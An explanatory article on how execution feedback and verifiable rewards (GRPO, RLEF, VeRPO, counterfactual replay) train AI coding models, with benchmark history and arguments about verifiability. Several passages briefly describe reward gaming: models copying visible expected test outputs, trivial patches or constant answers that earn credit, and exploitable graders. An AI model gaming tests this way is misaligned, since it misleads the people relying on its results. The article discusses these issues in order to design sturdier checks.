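# Execution feedback and verifiable rewards in the progress of AI coding

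## What is execution feedback, and what progress is it said to explain?

Execution feedback is information from running code, such as a compiler's error messages, the program's output, or test results. AI developers use it to train language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write software. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the outcome becomes a score used to adjust the model. A score that comes from an automatic check, rather than from a person or a learned model, is called a verifiable reward. Between 2023 and early 2026, language models went from fixing a few per cent of the real software bugs in a standard collection to fixing about four in five. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek credit reinforcement learning for much of what their models can do in code.

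### One bug and two tests

An error in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows the parts involved. SymPy's `kernS` function turns a formula typed as text into an expression the library can manipulate. A user found that the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` crashed it, because for that formula the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The developers fixed the error and added a unit test, a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. This test gives `kernS` the same text and checks that it returns 2x/(x−1). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the case as an example of a well-posed problem.

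The new test is a fail-to-pass test because it crashes on the old code and succeeds on the repaired code. It cannot show whether the repair has broken something else. Pass-to-pass tests, which succeed before the change and must still succeed after it, check for that. `kernS` is meant to keep a formula such as 2(x + y) as the user typed it, where SymPy would otherwise multiply it out, so a suitable pass-to-pass test would check that it still does this. If a programmer fixed the crash by deleting every line that mentions `kern`, the fail-to-pass test would succeed but the pass-to-pass test would fail.

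Running such tests requires a compiler or an interpreter. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can execute and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Python's interpreter does a similar job while the program runs, and the crash in `kernS` appeared as one of its error messages. Nobody knows in advance what a model's code will do, so it runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which it cannot reach other systems. The bug report, the unrepaired code and the tests make up one task. The tests are the grader, which assigns the score, and the developers' own repair is the gold patch. The model receives the bug report and the code, but not the tests or the gold patch.

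### How a language model comes to write code

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model on which DeepSeek built its reasoning system R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Later stages depend heavily on pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the base model can already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then selects the good ones and makes them more frequent.

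Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model to predict text, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples for it to imitate, such as questions with good answers or recordings of successful work. SFT takes little compute and gives the developer close control over the result, but the model can learn only what the examples contain. Human answers tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them, and DeepSeek's researchers suspected that imitating such answers holds a model back.

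Distillation trains one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which then reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. A small model can thus acquire skills that another model learned through reinforcement learning, without having that training itself, which makes it harder to tell what caused any later gain.

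In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying examples. A grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version used for the early chat assistants, the score comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences. With a verifiable reward, the score comes from a program instead.

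The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude as products of many rounds of training, rather than a single pass through these stages in order. The rounds can include training specialised models and merging their weights. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published the full details.

### Reading a test result and learning from it

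A test result can help a model in two ways. The model can read the error message while it works and revise its program, which leaves its weights unchanged. The result can also serve as the reward in training, which changes the weights and so affects every later conversation, whether or not the model received the error message. Discussions of execution feedback often fail to distinguish the two.

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used test results both as feedback and as the basis for a reward in an experiment at Meta. A Llama model wrote a solution to a competitive programming problem, and the system ran it against a few public tests. If any failed, the system added the results and error messages to the conversation and asked for another solution, up to three in all. The system then ran the last program against a separate set of private tests, whose results the model never received.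 One complete attempt, from first response to last, is called a rollout. Each rollout earned a reward of +1 if every test passed and −1 if any failed. The researchers kept the private tests separate because a model that can read the expected outputs may copy them into its next program.

Before the training, reading the feedback hardly helped. Llama 3.1 70B was allowed three programs per problem on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. It solved 26.2% of the test problems when it wrote the three programs independently, and 27.4% when it revised one program using the test results. OpenAI's GPT-4o did slightly worse with feedback (24.3%) than without it (25.3%). After the training, the Llama model solved 30.3% with independent programs and 40.1% with feedback. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the true messages with ones from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, the trained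 models became much worse at repairing their errors, so they had been using the content of the messages.

Here, the models learned to use test results during a task by being trained with test results as rewards. The null result for models without this training is from 2024, so it can't be assumed to apply to current models, many of which have had far more such training.

### From CodeRL to repository agents

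Test-based rewards predate the rapid gains in AI coding. In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce trained a model of 770 million parameters, tiny by present standards. The reward was −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed when run, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. They also let the model regenerate programs in response to example tests. The system set a record on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, by solving a little over 2% of the problems with a single attempt and just over 20% with a thousand attempts at each. These results suggest that test-based rewards do not achieve much by themselves when the underlying model rarely writes a correct program.

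OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to make productive use of its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It ranked in the 89th percentile on questions from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. OpenAI also entered a special version, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it generated 10,000 candidate programs per subtask and chose among them using an elaborate hand-written strategy. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1's general-purpose successor, o3, cleared the gold-medal threshold on the same problems with 1,000 samples per problem, a much simpler selection method and only 50 submissions. OpenAI concluded that large-scale RL alone can reach the state of the art in coding. The comparison doesn't fully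 support that conclusion, because o3 was also a newer model with fresher training data.

*Tulu 3* (November 2024), an openly published recipe for post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The paper described the method as a simpler form of reinforcement learning with execution feedback, but did not apply it to code. Its rewards came from matching the answers to mathematics problems and from checking whether a response obeyed explicit constraints. The effects were modest. The smaller of the two models for which the paper gives full before-and-after scores rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics and stayed at 83.9% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for post-training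 against any automatically checkable signal, including code. Models were already being trained this way on code at least two years before the term appeared.

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, with an account of its training. A preliminary version, R1-Zero, went from pretraining to RL without SFT. For competition programming, the reward came from a compiler and predefined test cases. R1-Zero solved 50.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, and the finished R1, after further rounds of SFT and RL, solved 65.9%. The Codeforces rating rose from 1,444 for R1-Zero to 2,029 for R1. The share of bugs fixed in real projects rose much less, from 43.2% to 49.2%. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team had done little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt takes so long, and R1 was therefore not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model.

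Research has since focused mainly on real software projects. The systems studied are agents, which are models that work in many steps, opening files, running commands and editing code with tools supplied by surrounding software called a harness. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classes competition problems as needing few resources to check and repository tasks as needing many, and attributes the variety of rewards to that difference. SWE-Gym and DeepSWE still run the tests and train on the results. R2E-Gym combines tests with graders that don't run code. SWE-RL runs no code and rewards a patch for its similarity to the reference solution. A gain from RL on code therefore does not necessarily come from execution feedback.

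### The record, 2023–2026

The most cited evidence of progress is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that includes the SymPy bug. Its problems are resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and an agent succeeds only if its patch passes all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Lite is an easier subset, and Verified is a set of 500 problems that software developers screened for fairness in 2024. The figures below come from OpenAI's announcement of Verified, from *DeepSeek-R1*, and from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company gave up the benchmark.

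| Date | System | Problem set | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | GPT-4, early retrieval harness | Lite | 2.7% |
| By August 2024 | GPT-4, CodeR harness | Lite | 28.3% |
| August 2024 | Best agent on the leaderboard | Full | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open-source harness | Full | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open-source harness | Verified | 33.2% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Verified | 49.2% |
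| About August 2025 | Best reported score | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best reported score | Verified | 80.9% |

Much of the variation in the upper rows does not come from better models. GPT-4's score rose tenfold with a better harness, and GPT-4o's doubled when OpenAI removed unfair or impossible problems. The rise on the Verified set from 33.2% to 80.9% in eighteen months is harder to attribute to such changes, although harnesses also improved over that period. The Verified problems are also rather small; the developers who screened them judged that fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

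OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, saying that many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests and that the leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

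METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can manage. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not show how long the model can run unattended. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, of January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days from 2024 on. The upper end is uncertain. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more, it warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that point with its present tasks.

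Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting competing curves to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data in which to detect a break.

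Execution feedback is said to have made AI coding advance unusually fast. The timing fits, and Epoch AI observes that the measures showing faster progress are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more computation at the time of use all arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. A further claim is that the same training can keep producing gains as long as there are programs to run and tests to run them against. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the broadest version of this claim, describing "immense potential for solving any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however hard the task may be for people.

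## How does a test result change a model?

A test run produces a score, which a training algorithm turns into small changes to the model's billions of weights. The usual algorithm for verifiable rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a pass has a large effect on the model if most of the other attempts failed, and no effect if they all passed.

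### One update, step by step

Suppose the model is training on the SymPy crash caused by the unset variable `kern`. The training system presents the same bug report and faulty code eight times. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the eight rollouts differ. The system runs the tests on each patch and assigns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Say two patches pass and six fail.

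GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ the mean reward of the group and σ the standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary), the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

When k of the G rollouts pass, μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Here k = 2 and G = 8, so μ = 0.25 and σ = √12/8 = 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero because the two passes contribute +3.46 and the six failures contribute −3.46.

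Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. If both passing patches gave `kern` a starting value and the failing ones did not, the model becomes more likely to set a starting value. The model uses the same weights for all its work, so the change also affects how it handles similar bugs in other programs.

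Two safeguards keep the model from changing too much at once. For each token, GRPO tries to increase this quantity, which it averages over the tokens of a rollout and then over the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The ratio ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a passing rollout had a probability of 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 brings no further benefit. Clipping matters only when the developers make several updates from the same rollouts, since ρ is 1 for the first update. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04, determines how heavily that movement is penalized.

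GRPO modifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the group's average score. In the original experiments, the scores came from a learned reward model for mathematics, with 64 attempts per question, but the formula works equally well with test results.

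### Why tasks of middling difficulty count most

If all eight patches pass or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from bugs that it always fixes or never fixes.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general result for pass/fail rewards. Leaving aside the clipping and the KL term, the update from one group is:

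g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Here s̄₊ is the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the passing rollouts more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the failing ones. The difference between them gives the direction of the update, and σ scales its size. For groups of eight, the formulas give these values:

| Rollouts that pass | σ | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
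| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rollout has the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group to pass, but σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is highest when half the rollouts pass. In this sense, a model learns the most from tasks of medium difficulty. But σ isn't a complete measure of learning, because passing and failing rollouts can differ a lot or a little, and a large update isn't necessarily useful.

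Hard tasks are also likely to produce no update. If the model solves a task with probability p, all G rollouts have the same outcome with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that probability is less than 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would all pass or all fail. Larger groups make this less likely but take more compute. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the expected number of attempts needed to obtain at least one pass and one failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at a success rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%.

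*DAPO* (2025) describes a common remedy called dynamic sampling. The system discards groups in which the attempts all passed or all failed, and tries more tasks until it has a full batch of mixed groups. In the paper's experiments, training reached the same performance faster. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that reports of such training usually count only the updates, though the system may have generated several times as many rollouts as it used.

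Discarding groups also changes what the model learns. The hardest tasks are among the most likely to drop out, so training concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for this reason and gives hard tasks more attempts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) identifies another effect. On a task with a 5% success rate, about 70% of failed rollouts are in groups of eight where every rollout failed, so their advantage would have been zero. Removing them gives the average remaining failure a much stronger effect. The average pass has about the same effect as before, because a pass on a hard task was almost certain to be in a mixed group anyway. The model therefore learns mainly to avoid the wrong answers it has given, and less to repeat its rare right ones.

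Researchers also disagree about dividing by σ. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, making the size of the update proportional to σ² and so reducing the influence of very hard and very easy tasks. Its developers regard the extra weight that GRPO gives those tasks as a bias. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest tasks while Dr. GRPO stalled, suggesting that the extra weight is useful. But the simulation gave each of its 6,000 tasks a separate adjustable probability, whereas learning one task affects the others in a language model.

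### One score for many turns

An agent acts many times before the final tests run. In the RLEF experiment, the Llama model wrote up to three programs for a single reward of +1 or −1. Gehring and colleagues trained it with PPO and subtracted 0.2 for any response that did not contain valid code. Their value model predicted the remaining reward once, at the start of each turn. The turn's advantage was the actual reward from that point on minus the prediction, and every token in the response received the same advantage.

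Suppose the value model predicts −0.4 before the first program. That program fails a public test, and the prediction for the second turn is −0.6. If the second program then passes every test, ignoring the KL penalty, the second response has an advantage of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the first has 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Training makes the faulty first program more likely too, because the rollout ended with a program that passed.

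Despite this, the method worked better than the alternatives that Gehring and colleagues tried. They gave each version of the 70-billion-parameter model three turns per problem and tested it on problems outside the training set:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 27.5% |
| SFT on successful multi-turn rollouts | 27.2% |
| RL on single responses | 32.9% |
| RL on rollouts of up to three turns | 40.1% |

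The SFT rollouts came from the same 70B model, so imitating its own successes gave no benefit on new problems. RL on single responses helped, but training the model in the multi-turn loop it would later work in produced a larger gain. Before RL, the model often resubmitted the same program after feedback that it was wrong, but afterwards it made larger changes between attempts. The 8B model improved from 10.5% to 16.0% with multi-turn RL, and hardly at all with RL on single responses. The experiment was narrow, since the models only had to improve one short program at a time.

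Credit assignment means deciding which actions deserve credit for the final result. It becomes much harder when an agent takes fifty steps in a repository. An agent may find the right file and then break the code with a careless edit. Under GRPO, all of its tokens receive the same negative advantage, including those that led to the right file. In a successful rollout, a pointless command receives the same positive advantage as the edit that fixed the bug.

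Training can succeed anyway because the errors partly cancel. Pointless commands occur in both passing and failing rollouts, so the algorithm raises their probability in some groups and lowers it in others. Helpful actions occur more often in passing rollouts, so their probability rises over time. Longer rollouts contain more irrelevant actions for each important one, so it takes more rollouts to tell them apart.

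### Partial credit

Researchers call a pass/fail reward "sparse" and a more detailed one "dense". One way to make a reward denser is to give it more possible values, such as the fraction of tests passed. GRPO can then rank programs even when none of them passes every test. Another way is to give the model rewards at more points in a rollout, which helps with credit assignment. Neither change guarantees that a higher score means a better program.

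Rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes can reinforce wrong solutions. Suppose a problem calls for the answer YES or NO, and NO is correct in half of the tests. A program that always prints NO scores 0.5. If the other seven programs in its group score 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. A fully correct program would get the same advantage in its place, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the difference in scale. Repository tasks have a similar weakness. If a task has 1 fail-to-pass test and 99 pass-to-pass tests, a patch that changes nothing scores 99%, while one that fixes the bug but makes two of the other tests fail scores 98%.

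In *VeRPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make partial credit more reliable. Their method gives each test the weight exp(−2ρ), where ρ (unrelated to the ratio above) is the share of the model's current programs that pass it. A test that 10% of programs pass gets a weight of 0.82, and one that 90% pass gets 0.17. Nine easy tests together would still outweigh one hard test, so VeRPO also divides each weight by a measure of how many tests have a similar pass rate, which makes the nine easy tests count for roughly as much as one.

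In VeRPO, a program's reward at each turn is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. VeRPO compares this reward with those of the other programs in the group and adds the result to an advantage for the whole rollout, which depends only on whether the final program passes every test. It gives slightly less reward for solutions that take more turns, and it does not divide by the standard deviation.

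The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 7,400 programming problems. When the model could make up to four attempts at a problem, VeRPO raised the average score on six benchmarks by 3.13 percentage points over GRPO with a pass/fail reward. With a single attempt, the gain was 1.26 points. Their comparisons of different rewards, all with several attempts allowed, show where the improvement came from:

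| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, ordinary GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% | 60.91% |
| Fraction of tests passed, no pass/fail reward | 29.64% | 33.36% | 59.45% |
| Pass/fail, with VeRPO's other changes | 30.64% | 34.68% | 61.58% |
| The same, plus fraction of tests passed | 32.00% | 35.75% | 61.23% |
| The same, plus difficulty weights only | 30.57% | 35.11% | 60.00% |
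| Full VeRPO | 33.07% | 40.44% | 62.52% |

The largest gain was 8.83 points, on the Codeforces problems. About three of those points came from VeRPO's other changes to GRPO, without any partial credit. Using only the plain fraction of tests passed as the reward was worse than pass/fail on two of these three benchmarks. Adding that fraction to a pass/fail reward helped on two and slightly hurt on the third. Weighting tests by difficulty without the second correction was worse still on BigCodeBench. Partial credit can evidently help, but the benefit depends on details whose effects were hard to predict, and the evidence comes from one small model.

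Wang and colleagues also measured how often a group produced no update. This happened in 60–70% of groups under ordinary GRPO and in fewer than 25% under VeRPO. Average scores improved only modestly despite this large drop, so an update is not necessarily useful. VeRPO's extra calculation took 0.1 seconds per training iteration, so this kind of partial credit takes very little time to compute once the tests have run.

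### Replaying from a saved state

Partial credit still cannot show whether opening a certain file or making a certain edit was a good decision. To judge that, it helps to know what would have happened otherwise. This is possible in software because the system can save the sandbox's state, restore it later and let the agent try something else.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this to score individual steps. After each rollout, their system selects up to four steps at which the model was uncertain, preferring steps that change files. It restores the sandbox to the moment before each step, has the model choose a different action and lets it continue to the end. The original step's advantage is the original rollout's reward minus the alternative's. All other steps keep the usual comparison with the group's average.

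Suppose the agent fixed `kernS` by giving `kern` a starting value. In the replay, it instead deletes the lines that mention `kern`, and a pass-to-pass test fails. The original edit then has an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1. If the deletion had also passed, the advantage would have been zero, whereas plain GRPO would have rewarded the original edit for being part of a successful rollout. The tests still produce only a pass or a fail, and all the extra detail comes from running more of them.

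The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 repository tasks that had given consistent results when run repeatedly. The model solved 41.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% with ordinary GRPO on the same number of original rollouts. But the replays increased computation time from 188 to 321 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training. Li and colleagues therefore also ran GRPO for as long as the replay method had taken on the same machine. GRPO completed 37,824 rollouts, compared with 24,000 for the replay method, but the model solved only 36.7% of the problems.

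Some of this gain could have come from exploring more alternatives, so the researchers also tried using the same replays as training examples. Whenever an alternative passed and the original failed, they trained the model on the alternative with ordinary GRPO. With a smaller compute budget of 48 H100-hours per run, this method solved 34.4% of problems, compared with 33.3% for plain GRPO and 36.2% when the replays were used to score steps. This supports the view that much of the improvement came from better credit assignment, not just better examples.

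The method depends on replays that are exact and use few resources. In a single run at the smaller budget, the advantage over GRPO shrank when saving, restoring and replaying took twice the resources, and disappeared when they took four times as much (33.2% against 33.4%). The comparison is also noisy because the model makes further random choices after the selected step, so one branch may pass and the other fail for reasons unrelated to that step. Work that changes something outside the sandbox, such as sending a message to a customer, would be difficult to replay.

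### How much information is in a pass or a fail?

Even with better credit assignment, a long rollout ends in very little feedback. The philosopher Toby Ord considers what this means for AI progress in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). His unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is:

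H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail test result carries the most information, an average of 1 bit, when the model has a 50% chance of passing. The average falls to 0.81 bits at a 25% chance and 0.29 bits at 5%, because failure is then the expected result. A pass/fail reward therefore provides at most one bit per rollout on average, however long the rollout is.

In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token at every position. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord estimates that the model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. Based on figures for DeepSeek-R1, he estimates that a reasoning rollout exceeds 10,000 tokens, so the model gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million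 tokens per rollout, or less than 0.000001 bits per token. He concludes that the shift to RL has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This reduction should grow as agents take on longer tasks.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the basic comparison, adds the compute needed to generate the rollouts, and treats the success of RL as a puzzle. Part of the explanation is that the value of information varies. Ord himself points out that much of what a model can learn in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while the outcome of a task is nearly always relevant to doing it.

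The GRPO run by Li and colleagues used 24,000 pass/fail results, which contain at most 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, about as much as a page of plain text. The trained model solved 36.4% of SWE-bench Verified, whereas the same model before this training had solved about 23% in two standard harnesses. A page of text is too short to explain how to repair software, but it could be enough to make a pretrained model favour some of the things it already does over others. This leaves open whether RL can also produce abilities that the model lacked.

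The one-bit limit also applies only to the reward. An agent's rollout contains error messages, program output and file contents. The model does not learn to predict this text during RL, but the text influences which actions the model takes, and so what the update reinforces. Ord's figure is therefore not a strict limit on what a coding agent's weights can absorb from its environment.

Partial credit could also raise the limit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. VeRPO's modest gains are consistent with that doubt. Counterfactual Rollout Replay obtains up to four additional results per rollout for about 1.7 times the computation. This improves the ratio of results to computation, but by far too little to close a gap of a thousandfold or more.

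LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it performs as well as full training in RL even when the added set is very small, as the company had predicted from the small amount of information in the rewards. The result is also a reason not to judge the size of an improvement by the number of bits in the rewards, since adjusting this small set of weights was enough to match everything that full RL training achieved in these experiments.

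Ord suspects that this inefficiency makes the gains from RL narrower than those from pretraining. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, while RL can make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on without improving it much elsewhere. If he is right, models trained heavily on code should improve quickly at programming and much more slowly at work they weren't trained on in this way.

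## Why does code suit this training better than most work?

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scores. A GRPO run that takes 32 tasks at a time and makes 32 attempts at each needs 1,024 scores to update the weights once. Computers can run that many test suites in parallel. If each attempt were legal advice that took a lawyer half an hour to assess, scoring one update would take 512 hours, or about three months for a full-time lawyer.

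### What a good check needs

The tests for the `kernS` bug run quickly without human help, and they give the same patch the same result every time, so the model does not learn from chance results. The training system can reset the sandbox to the unrepaired code before each attempt, which makes the scores within a group comparable. If the pass-to-pass tests are thorough, a patch is unlikely to pass without repairing the function. SymPy is one of thousands of projects with recorded bugs and tests, so a model can practise on varied problems instead of memorising a few.

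It takes deliberate effort to design a check that is hard to pass without doing the work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of tasks in which an agent keeps extending its own earlier code, the tests for each new requirement include cases that the previous version fails, so an agent earns nothing by leaving its code unchanged. Some of the tests come from public collections, and an agent could copy the expected answers into its program. To guard against this, the grader also runs altered versions, such as tests for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum with different account balances.

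Few other kinds of work have all of these properties:

| | Code | Mathematics | Essay writing | Legal advice | Laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Compilers and tests | Answer keys and proof checkers | Spelling, length and similar details | Details such as whether a cited case exists | Only where a simulation or robot can test the result |
| Time to a result | Seconds to many minutes | Usually seconds | Minutes to hours of reading | Up to years, if it takes a court ruling | Hours to years |
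| Same result if repeated | Usually | Almost always | Readers disagree | Lawyers and judges disagree | Measurements vary |
| Hard to pass without doing the task | If the tests are thorough | Yes for proofs, less so for final answers | Not for automatic checks | Not for automatic checks | Depends on the experiment |
| Same starting point each time | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a draft, but not for a real dispute | Often needs fresh samples |
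| Varied tasks with a check | Hundreds of thousands | Many with answers, fewer with formal proofs | Few | Few | Few |

Mathematics comes closest to code, and its best checks are stricter. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Programmers can get similar strictness from a program verifier, which tries to prove that code meets a formal description of what it should do. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards from such verifiers. Its score on DafnyBench, a benchmark of programs with formal proofs, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. But somebody has to write the formal description, and few software projects have one. Many have ordinary tests, because programmers write them for their own use. Code's main advantage over mathematics is therefore its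 large supply of realistic tasks that come with a check.

Checking an essay can take longer than writing it because, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, every statement has to be fact-checked. In his example from science, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a moment, but evaluating it would take years. Automating part of the research doesn't remove the difficulty. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a reward based on an accurate record of what an agent did can still reinforce an outdated fact if the agent found it in an old copy of a source.

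In law, the closest equivalent to a test is the outcome of a dispute, which also depends on the other side and the judge, and nobody can rerun the case with different advice. Martin Monperrus, who includes law among his examples, has a rule against pairing "an infinite producer with a finite checker". Generating legal training data could easily break that rule, since a model can draft advice far faster than lawyers can read it.

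*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which studies rewards for coding agents built on Alibaba's Qwen models, describes choosing a reward as a trade-off. A reward should be easy to produce in bulk, reflect what the user wants, and be hard for a model to exploit, but most methods manage only two of these. Unit tests are easy to run in bulk and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wants. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are too slow. Most essays and legal advice have no equivalent of the unit test, so developers have to choose between language-model judges and experts.

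### Does ease of checking predict what AI learns?

Wei predicts, in what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that all tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". By verifiable he means that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He argues that such tasks allow many training updates, each with a lot of information.

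Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he says that for an AI to "practice" something, the environment must be resettable, allow many attempts, and reward each attempt automatically. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes his conclusion: "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". Karpathy thinks this explains why models excel at mathematics and code but lag at creative and strategic work.

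Factoring large numbers is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Wei's prediction excludes such cases because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. This also makes it harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which unsolved tasks are solvable.

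Progress in AI coding depended on better pretrained models as well as easy testing. Programs were as easy to test in 2022 as they are now, yet CodeRL's small model rarely solved a problem on its first attempt. Evaluation speed also mattered. DeepSeek blamed slow evaluation for R1's small gains on real software projects.

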